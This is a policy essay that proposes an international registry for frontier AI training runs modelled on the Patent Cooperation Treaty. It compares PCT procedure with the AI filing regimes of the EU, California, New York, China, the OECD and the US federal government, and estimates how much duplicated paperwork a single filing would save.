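# The Patent Cooperation Treaty as a model for an international registry of frontier AI training runs

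## How the patent treaty works and what an AI registry would copy

The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) sets out how inventors apply for patents in more than one country. Governments signed it in Washington in 1970, and it has operated since 1978. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, counted 159 member states in August 2026 in its guide *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026). An inventor files a single application, which counts in every member state from the filing date. One patent office searches older publications for all the members, and the application becomes public. Each state then decides, under its own law, whether to grant a patent. The shared stage is called the international phase, and the separate decisions make up the national phase.

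Several authors on AI policy want governments to keep registries of the most powerful models, in which developers would record how much computation went into a model and what they know about its dangers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) both propose national registries. A company that offers one model in thirty countries could then have to register it thirty times, much as an inventor without the PCT would have to apply separately to thirty patent offices. Under a registry modelled on the treaty, the company would file once and the filing would receive one shared assessment, but each state would still make its own decision. Whether this would suit AI depends on how the arrangement works for patents and whether its parts have real counterparts in AI training.

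### Patents and the twelve-month priority right

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. A state grants it for a limited time, generally 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for others skilled in the field to reproduce it. According to WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026), the invention must be new, involve an inventive step (a skilled person would not have found it obvious), and have an industrial use. Examiners judge novelty and inventive step against the "prior art", meaning everything that was public before a certain date.

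Patents are territorial. A Japanese patent gives its owner no power to stop a factory in France from using the invention, so an inventor who wants protection there needs a French patent as well. Under Article 4bis of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property, an 1883 treaty, patents for the same invention in different countries are independent, including in the grounds for annulling them, so the French patent stands even if a court in Tokyo annuls the Japanese one.

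Because patents are territorial, an inventor who applies in one country at a time risks losing protection in the later ones. Suppose the inventor applies in Japan in January, demonstrates the invention at a trade fair in March and applies in France in September. A French examiner would ordinarily count the demonstration as prior art, so the invention would no longer qualify as new. To avoid this, the inventor would have to apply everywhere at once.

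The Paris Convention deals with this through a right of priority. Anyone who has properly filed a patent application in one member country has twelve months to file in the others. Nothing that happens in the interval, such as a publication, a sale or a rival's filing, can invalidate those later applications. When judging novelty, the French office treats the September application as if it had arrived on the January date, which is called the priority date. The first application only has to be good enough to establish a date, and the right survives even if the Japanese office later rejects that application.

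An inventor on this route has only twelve months to file a separate application in every country of interest, each in the local form and usually in the local language. In 1970 the treaty's drafters estimated that preparations for filing abroad had to begin three to nine months before the priority year ended. Each office that examines applications then searches for prior art itself, although the invention is the same everywhere.

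### Why governments agreed to share the work

The PCT's founders set out to reduce that repetition. On 29 September 1966, the Executive Committee of the Paris Union, the association of states party to the Paris Convention, adopted the recommendation that led to the treaty. In the text, reproduced in WIPO's *The Need for Improving the Functioning of the PCT System* (2010), the committee noted that patent offices faced constantly growing numbers of increasingly complex applications, many of which duplicated applications in other countries. It asked the director of BIRPI, WIPO's predecessor, to urgently study ways to reduce duplicated effort for both applicants and patent offices. The burden on offices was already heavy. In 1969, the United Kingdom received 38,000 applications from abroad, West Germany 34,000 and the United States 31,000.

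The drafters also wanted to help developing countries judge patent applications, an aim that matters at least as much for AI. Most of these countries granted patents without examining the applications, because they lacked the technical staff and document collections that a search requires. Under the treaty they would receive a search report from an experienced office and could use it to refuse undeserving applications. Nine of the 18 states that belonged to the treaty when it began operating on 1 June 1978 were African. The United States and the Soviet Union were also among the 18.

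Of the two motives, the gap in expertise applies to AI better than the workload does, because many states will have to judge AI models they cannot test. Patent offices were struggling with tens of thousands of foreign applications a year, but only a small number of companies train frontier models, so their filings are unlikely to overwhelm any government.

### One invention, from first filing to national decisions

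Take a small Swedish firm that has invented a valve for heart pumps and hopes to sell it in several countries.

In **month 0**, the firm applies to the Swedish patent office for a national patent. The filing date becomes the priority date, and the treaty's later time limits run from it.

In month 12, before the priority year ends, the firm files an international application with a receiving office, which accepts PCT applications and gives them a filing date. The firm may use the Swedish office again, the European Patent Office, or the International Bureau, the part of WIPO that handles PCT files. Under Article 11 of the treaty, the receiving office checks whether the applicant may file there, whether the application is in the right language and names the applicant, and whether it appears to contain a description and at least one claim, a passage that defines what the patent would cover. The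 office does not assess whether the valve is new or useful. If an item is missing, the office invites the firm to supply it, and the filing date becomes the day the correction arrives.

From that date, the application has the effect of a national application in all 159 states. The firm pays an international filing fee of 1,330 Swiss francs, a search fee of roughly 150 to 2,000 francs and a small handling charge. The receiving office keeps one copy of the application, sends another to the International Bureau and sends a third to the office that will do the search.

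**About month 16**, an International Searching Authority sends the firm its results. The member states have given this task to established patent offices, 22 of them national (including those of China, Japan and the United States) and four regional. The international search report lists earlier documents that bear on the invention and marks how each affects its novelty or inventive step. It comes with a non-binding written opinion on whether the valve looks patentable. This opinion normally forms the basis of the final international report, which must not state whether the invention is patentable under any particular state's law. The firm can now amend its claims once, withdraw, or wait.

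**At month 18**, the International Bureau publishes the application and the search report in PATENTSCOPE, a free online database. Until then, outsiders may see the file only with the applicant's consent, and the Bureau never publishes an application that is withdrawn in time. An applicant who receives a discouraging report at month 16 therefore has a few weeks to withdraw and keep the invention secret.

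The firm can take two optional steps before the international phase ends. It may ask a different authority for a supplementary search, which helps when much of the relevant literature is in another language. It may also request a preliminary examination, in which it can amend the application and argue its case with an examiner. This examination ends with another non-binding report at about month 28.

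By **month 30**, the firm chooses the states in which it still wants a patent and enters the national phase there, paying each office's fee and supplying translations where necessary. Before then, no national office may start work on the application unless the firm expressly asks it to. The application lapses in the states the firm doesn't choose. Under Article 27 of the treaty, no state may impose its own requirements on the form or contents of the application, but every state may set its own conditions of patentability and take measures for its national security. The Swedish office could therefore grant the patent as it stands, the American office could grant a narrower one, and the Indian office could refuse.

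The treaty produces an international application, but there is no international patent. National or regional offices grant any patents that follow.

The PCT system received 636 applications in its first seven months. In 2025, inventors and companies filed 275,900 through 92 receiving offices, according to the executive summary of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). Applicants from China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany filed 78% of the total, and the European and Chinese patent offices wrote 57% of the search reports. In 2024, the latest year with figures, applicants made 645,100 entries into the national phase. The PCT accounted for 53.3% of all patent applications filed abroad that year, and most of the rest went directly to foreign offices.

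The two totals work out to roughly two to three national entries per application, though the years differ and some applicants drop out altogether. The ratio suggests that applicants use the treaty to pay once for thirty months in which they can still seek a patent in any of 159 member states, and then pursue one in only a few. It doesn't show how far the national offices rely on the shared search.

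### Frontier training runs, FLOP and safety dossiers

A large AI model is a neural network, a long series of calculations governed by numerical settings called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those settings until the network's output fits the training data. A frontier training run trains a model at or near the largest scale or highest capability of its time, so the runs that qualify change as the technology advances. Hadfield, a legal scholar, describes a frontier model as one just beyond those that governments already have information about.

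Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A legislator can turn such a figure into a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

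A training run's FLOP count measures its size but indicates very little about what the resulting model can do. A registry would therefore also need a safety dossier containing the developer's documents on the model's dangerous capabilities, tests, safeguards, and security against theft. The closest existing equivalent is the Safety and Security Model Report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that have signed the code must submit the report before they release a model and update it as the risks change. The report covers the risks they have identified, the steps they have taken to address them, and any evaluation by outsiders. A shared filing would depend on test results that others can audit and that a developer can pass on to regulators and other companies, and Tech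 Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* stresses that documents of this kind make both possible.

Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can run the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Internal deployment is use inside the company, which may begin long before any public release.

Territory matters again when a model is deployed publicly, because a state can decide whether a company may offer the model to people within its borders, much as it decides whether to grant a patent there. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and international security, uses the term "regulatory sovereignty" for the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content, and regards it as the most direct source of fragmented regulation. The PCT took a modest approach to the same difficulty in patent law, making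 the paperwork uniform while leaving each state's power to decide unchanged.

### From treaty parts to registry parts

Existing registry proposals already describe most of what a filing could contain. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries for large generative models in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023). They would have set the threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. AI models have since far surpassed that level, which shows how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In its current form, the proposal asks developers to disclose the computation, the data, the number of parameters, their tests, and what they know of a model's capabilities and risks. Only the government would see the disclosures. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it,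 and the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. McKernon and colleagues add, among other items, the model's general architecture and the developer's security standards, and would have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year.

Neither proposal would require a government to approve a model before release. McKernon and colleagues expressly leave out licences and mandatory standards. They want national registries to be compatible with international standards, but do not go as far as a single filing with effect in many countries. The PCT model would add a way for one filing to lead to separate decisions in many countries.

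No published proposal appears to have taken that step. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new international bodies and the organisations they were modelled on, which include neither the PCT nor WIPO. Two of the proposals come fairly close. Mulgan and others suggested a Global AI Observatory that would, among other tasks, keep a registry of crucial AI systems. Trager and others suggested an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, with trade barriers against those that fail. Neither proposal would have a developer file once for many states. More recent work has mostly drawn on arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as templates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*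 (2025), a plan for pausing large training runs, draws on nuclear and chemical weapons inspection, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls.

The registry examined here is hypothetical. It combines the PCT's procedure with contents from the published registry proposals, and nobody has proposed this combination. The table shows which parts of the PCT would correspond to which parts of the registry.

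| Part of the PCT | What it does for patents | Counterpart in the AI registry |
|---|---|---|
| International application | Describes an invention and claims protection for it | A filing that gives a training run's computation in FLOP, with a safety dossier |
| Receiving office | Checks the form of an application and gives it a date | An office in the filing state, where the developer files |
| Priority date and filing date | Fix the point for judging novelty; give the application effect in all member states | A registration date that every member state recognises and from which time limits run |
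| International Searching Authority | Searches the prior art for all members | An assessing authority: a public body appointed to test the model or review its dossier for all members |
| Search report and written opinion | List earlier documents and give a non-binding view | An assessment report with a non-binding view of the model's risks |
| International Bureau | Stores files, passes them on and publishes them | A central secretariat |
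| Publication at month 18 | Discloses the whole application | A public summary, with the rest open only to governments |
| National phase | Each office grants or refuses a patent | Each deciding state allows, restricts or refuses deployment |
| Assembly of member states | Appoints the searching authorities | An assembly that appoints assessing authorities and sets the compute threshold |

Some of these pairs match less closely than they appear to in a table. An inventor applies because a patent is worth having, while a developer would file because the law required it. A refusal in the national phase would also have a different effect. If the Indian office refuses a patent on the heart valve, the Swedish firm and its competitors may still sell valves in India, but if a state refused deployment, the developer could not offer the model there. In that respect, the registry's national phase would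 be more like approving a medicine than granting a patent.

A fictional case shows how the parts would fit together. Larkfield, an AI developer in state A, is preparing a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its engineers will use the finished model first, and some months later the company wants to sell access in states A, B and C. State B is a large market with a public institute that can test frontier models. State C is small, and nobody in its government can test them.

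If all three countries keep separate registries, Larkfield fills in three sets of forms, B's institute tests the model for B alone, and C has to rely on what the company tells it. Under the PCT pattern, Larkfield files once, with the receiving office in A, and the filing counts in B and C from the same day. An assessing authority, which could well be B's institute, examines the model and sends its report to all three governments. Each then decides for itself. A might allow the release, B might allow it only if Larkfield blocks certain uses, and C might refuse it.

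## What AI developers already have to file, and where

Larkfield's three sets of forms rest on the assumption that every state where it sells its model keeps a registry. As of December 2026, only a few governments require developers to file anything about a frontier model. The European Union and California already do, and New York will from 1 January 2027. China has required filings since 2022, though its reasons have little to do with the scale of training. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects voluntary reports. The US federal government has no filing law, but in June 2026 it forced a developer to take two models off the market.

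### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield's planned run would use twelve times that amount. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

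This period can begin before training. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission's AI Office expects them to estimate the total before a large run and to notify the office if the estimate is above the threshold, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply in full. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this class.

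The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the more substantial documents. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. Each signatory writes a Framework of company-wide procedures, which sets out the risk levels it recognises, the safeguards required at each level, and its estimate of when a model will reach a higher level. It must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

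The Safety and Security Model Report is due by the day of each model's release. The developer describes the model's design, training and past uses, justifies its view that the risks are acceptable, and names the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a sketch of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The developer updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

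Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The public sees only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

A developer can release a model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for approval. But Article 93 in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request afterwards that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far the AI Office has said it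 prefers to hold technical discussions with developers first.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025). The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

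A large developer must publish on its website a framework that covers ten listed topics, including risk thresholds, outside testing, cybersecurity and internal use. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card, which many developers already issue with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where comparable disclosures go to regulators.

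The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. They can cover models the company never releases, which a registry of training runs would also be meant to cover.

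California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state cannot block a release, but its attorney general can seek a penalty. Legislators cut the maximum penalty to $1 million while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York copied most of California's requirements. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute threshold, revenue test, ten framework topics and transparency report contents as California's law. As in California, developers must file quarterly summaries of internal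 risk, but these go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The general deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also has something that looks like a registry. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and the office publishes a list of developers that have filed. Developers share the cost of the scheme. The office has no stated power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

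Both states have a provision close to the PCT's idea that a filing with one office counts in others. Either state may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rules then satisfies the state's, although New York still requires a copy of each report. The provision covers only incident reports and does not extend to foreign law.

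### China

Chinese law has two filing procedures for online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and neither uses a compute threshold. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, a provider must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publicly lists the filed algorithms, each with a registration number.

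The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for chatbots and similar services. A provider applies to the regulator's provincial branch, which passes the file to the national office. The technical standard behind the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". The law calls this a filing, but it is in effect a licence, because a public service cannot lawfully open until the regulator has accepted the filing. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

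The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could complete a frontier training run and use the model internally for months without filing under them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have nothing to file there. At present, the developers most likely to meet both the Chinese and the European requirements are Chinese companies that sell abroad.

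### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Only one existing arrangement lets a developer file a single report with an international body. It came out of the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participating companies answer 39 questions in seven groups, on subjects such as risk assessment, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers and invites yearly updates. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

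This resembles the international phase of the PCT in form, since companies send one questionnaire to one recipient and the answers are published, but it has no legal effect. The answers describe a company's general practices rather than a particular training run, nobody checks them against test results, and neither the EU nor the two American states accept them in place of their own documents. Companies' participation therefore shows that they will fill in a common form when little depends on their answers.

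### The US federal government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a framework around it (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). A model that scores above a set level becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). A draft in May had set that period at up to 90 days.

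All of this is formally voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes the clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that a compulsory permit system would have needed authority from Congress.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In practice, the whole public lost access, and the models did not return until 1 July. On 26 June, while they were still offline, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited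 number of organisations vetted by federal officials (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, argues that these events amount to a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) had made the same case in August. So had *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics. Its author had predicted such a system when the president signed the order, and took the Fable and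 GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation.

The argument is more persuasive about the government's power than about its procedure. Within a month the government had decided when, or to whom, two companies could offer their best models, and any developer planning a release would have noticed. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export controls, not under the new order, and OpenAI complied with a request. A licence normally comes with an application, criteria and a deadline, and the public can see none of these here. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact, and suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model's dangers. A company can't tell from any published document what it would have to file to avoid government intervention.

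### Where the documents overlap

The table sets the regimes side by side as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Documents | Recipient | Deadline | What is public | Can the authority block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, Framework, Model Report, incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission | Notification within two weeks; Model Report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | List of models; summaries where necessary | No prior approval, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
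| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Company website; Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by deployment; summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days | Framework and transparency report | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Company website; office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California, but incidents in 72 hours; statement every two years | Same as California, plus a list of filers | No, though a current statement is a condition of operating |
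| China | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Algorithm details, self-assessment, security assessment, test questions, keyword list | Cyberspace Administration and its provincial branches | Security assessment before launch; algorithm filing within ten working days of it | Lists of filed algorithms and services | Yes |
| Hiroshima framework | None (voluntary) | Answers to 39 questions | OECD | Yearly updates invited | The answers | No |
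| US federal order | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nothing official about the framework | Not under the order; export controls served that purpose in June |

California's and New York's requirements overlap almost completely. Their laws list the same ten topics for the framework, the same eleven items for a large developer's transparency report and the same four for an incident report, and both require the summary of internal risk. That makes 26 common items. New York's disclosure statement adds four more, so by this rough count 87% of New York's 30 items repeat what California already requires. New York aligned its law with California's deliberately, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment should make it easier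 for large developers to comply in both states.

Developers send much of the same material to Brussels. Each of California's ten topics has some counterpart in the EU code, although the code has less on internal use and technical standards. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, draws on both the code and SB 53. This suggests a company could write one framework for all three authorities and redact it for publication.

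The documents differ in substance, starting with the kinds of harm they must address. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that happens in one of three ways, such as through help with a chemical or biological weapon. The EU also counts threats to fundamental rights and harmful manipulation, which need not involve a single incident. China's list mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would therefore be useful in the EU and California but of little use in the Chinese assessment, whose 2,000 test questions would be of little use elsewhere.

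The rules for incident reports differ between jurisdictions, despite the reports' similar names. If thieves copied Larkfield's model weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would not have to file an incident report in California or New York for the theft alone, because those states' definitions cover stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. A common form could record the facts of the theft, but Larkfield's lawyers would still have to work out separately who was entitled to receive it and when.

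The filings also differ in detail. The EU receives test results and sample outputs, unredacted except where national security law requires redaction. The American states receive summaries, mostly through a public website. A developer can shorten a Model Report into a transparency report fairly easily, but an authority with only the transparency report can't reconstruct the evidence behind it.

### How much a single filing would save

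No published estimate seems to exist of how much work these regimes duplicate, but the texts allow a rough count. Suppose that Larkfield has more than $500 million in revenue and releases one model in 2027, with no incidents and one six-month update. It would make four submissions to the EU (the notification, the Framework, the Model Report and the update), six in California (the framework, the transparency report and four quarterly summaries) and seven in New York, where the disclosure statement comes on top. That is 17 submissions, which could be built from ten separate texts:

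17 − 2 (framework) − 1 (transparency report) − 4 (quarterly summaries) = 10

So seven of the 17, or about 41%, are repeats. Two of those seven already take no extra work, because one page on the company's website satisfies both states. A single filing would spare Larkfield the other five, which are an extra copy of its framework and four quarterly summaries emailed to a second address.

Few companies would benefit. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Even if all 15 were in Larkfield's position, they would save 75 submissions a year between them. The PCT handled 275,900 applications in 2025. Without it, an inventor who files abroad has to pay much sooner for translations and a fresh examination in each country. An AI developer,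 by contrast, runs its safety tests once and can send the results to every government that asks.

This count leaves out the cost of legal advice, which probably exceeds the cost of sending the documents, and it reflects the law at an early stage. If 30 jurisdictions each required their own version of California's six submissions, a developer would have to file 180 a year, and small differences between the forms would start to matter. Governments might reasonably want to agree on a common form before that happens, because agreement will be harder once each has built an office around its own.

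They would also have to decide how much the common form should contain. Under the PCT, no state may add its own requirements on the form or contents of an application. If the registry adopted the same rule and its form were as short as California's, the EU would lose the test results and sample outputs it now obtains under its code. If the form were as long as the EU's, developers would have to give every member state material that California's legislature chose not to require, and they would probably resist. Either way, the dispute would be about how much developers must disclose, and saving them five submissions would matter little in it.

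Authorities have a lot of work to do once the documents arrive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is a large staff for perhaps 15 developers, and few of the countries where those developers sell their models could afford one close to that size.

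A single filing would therefore help governments that receive nothing today more than it would help the companies that file. State C, which cannot test models itself, would get a dated dossier without passing a law like the EU's or persuading the company to answer its letters. American developers might not be free to give such a state the model itself for testing. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the federal framework bars sharing models with foreign governments.

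## What a filing date gives an inventor and what could replace it

Filing once would save Larkfield five submissions a year, which gives it little reason to welcome a registry. Inventors get much more from the PCT. They apply voluntarily and pay to do so because an early filing date can determine who owns an invention.

### How an application gets its date

Article 9 of the treaty lets any resident or national of a member state file an application. The Assembly of member states may extend this to applicants from countries that have joined the Paris Convention but not the PCT. Companies qualify easily because WIPO's *Regulations under the PCT* treat a company as a national of the state under whose law it exists and a resident of any state where it has a "real and effective" industrial or commercial establishment.

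The receiving office's check under Article 11(1) is deliberately shallow. According to the official notes to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty* (1970), the description doesn't have to be clear or complete at this stage. The office can turn away an applicant only if they obviously lack the right to file there, and a misspelled name is acceptable if the office can tell who the applicant is.

An applicant has two months to supply a missing element. Doing so ordinarily makes the filing date later, but WIPO's regulations allow some flexibility. If the heart-valve firm forgot to include its claims, but they appear in full in the earlier Swedish application, it can usually keep the original date by referring to that application. If it sends a missing page of drawings late, it can choose between the later date with the page and the earlier date without it.

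Article 14 covers lesser defects, such as a missing signature, title or abstract, which do not change the filing date. The office sets a deadline for correcting them, and the application counts as withdrawn if the applicant misses it or fails to pay the fees.

An application has three copies, and Article 12 treats the International Bureau's "record copy" as the true one. If that copy doesn't reach the Bureau in time, the application counts as withdrawn. Receiving offices took an average of 2.7 weeks to send it in 2025, according to WIPO.

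The international filing date is valuable because Article 11(3) of the current text of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)* requires every designated state to treat it as the date of a regular national application. Applicants originally had to name the states they wanted and pay a fee for each. WIPO's *PCT Receiving Office Guidelines* explain that filing the request now designates all contracting states.

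Nobody can revoke the filing date, but it has no effect in a state whose patent office or courts later find that the application broke the treaty's rules. If the receiving office rejects an application, the applicant can ask the national offices to review the decision.

The treaty's 159 member states accept a filing date from an office that has read almost none of the application. They risk little, because the date only gives the applicant a place in the queue and each state still decides whether to grant the patent. An AI registry could copy this filing step nearly unchanged. A clerk can confirm that a filing names a developer, gives a figure in FLOP and appears to contain a safety dossier, without judging the dossier's quality.

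### Two firms, one valve

Suppose the Swedish firm applies for a patent on its valve on 1 March 2027, and a Dutch firm that independently designed the same valve applies on 1 April. Both then file through the PCT and bring their applications to the European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for most of Europe.

Under Article 60(2) of the EPO's *European Patent Convention* (2026), when two people make the same invention independently, the right to the patent belongs to the one who filed first, provided that the office has published that application. Article 54(3) leads to the same result by counting the contents of the Swedish application against the novelty of the Dutch one, even though no outsider could read them on 1 April. According to the EPO's guidelines for examiners, in *Conflict with other European applications*, the priority dates decide which application is earlier,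 and the description and drawings count as well as the claims. The EPO will therefore refuse the Dutch firm's claim to the valve.

The Dutch firm may not be able to sell the valve either, even if it spent just as much on the design. After the Swedish firm's application is published in September 2028, the Swedish firm can claim reasonable compensation from anyone who uses its invention in the states the application covers. Once it has a patent, it can sue them in the national courts.

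The Dutch firm can still claim the coated valve if its application describes a coating that isn't in the Swedish one. The coating can even be an obvious addition, because the earlier application counts only against novelty and not against inventive step. According to the EPO's *Novelty*, later applicants can mostly redraft their claims to avoid the conflict. But the Dutch firm would still need the Swedish firm's permission to sell a coated valve that contains the Swedish firm's valve.

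Some countries also protect a firm that was using the invention in good faith before the priority date. Australia told WIPO that a patent should not stop people from continuing what they were already doing, and Spain lets earlier users continue under tighter conditions than a patent owner would face.

American law also favours the earlier filing. According to the USPTO, the American patent office, an inventor cannot patent something that another inventor's published application describes, if that application has the earlier effective filing date. A chapter of a legal treatise, *Description in Another's Earlier-Filed Published Application or Patent Under 35 U.S.C. §102(e)*, covers a real case in which the filings were about as far apart as those for the two valves. On 31 January 1911, an inventor, Clifford, filed an application that described but did not claim a welding apparatus. On 4 March,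 the company Davis-Bournonville applied for a patent on the same apparatus, which its inventor, Whitford, had designed. The company got its patent in 1912 and later sued a competitor, Milburn, which argued that Clifford's application made the patent invalid. The Supreme Court agreed with Milburn in 1926.

If the Swedish firm withdrew its application before publication, the Dutch firm could still get the patent. An inventor who wants the benefit of an early filing date has to let the public read the application.

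### Why priority has no counterpart in AI safety

Suppose Larkfield registers a training run on 1 March and a competitor registers a nearly identical one on 1 April. The competitor can still train its model and even release it before Larkfield does, because the earlier date gives Larkfield no power to object. Governments could in theory create such a power, but it would reward whichever company crossed the compute threshold first and give every developer a reason to hurry.

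Filing would also carry risks for developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons a developer might withhold information: rivals could exploit commercially sensitive details, admitting risks could damage the company's reputation, disclosures could expose it to lawsuits, and competitors might not report at all. The paper also warns that requiring developers to disclose safety test results could lead some to test less rigorously. Inventors disclose secrets too, but they can get an exclusive right in return.

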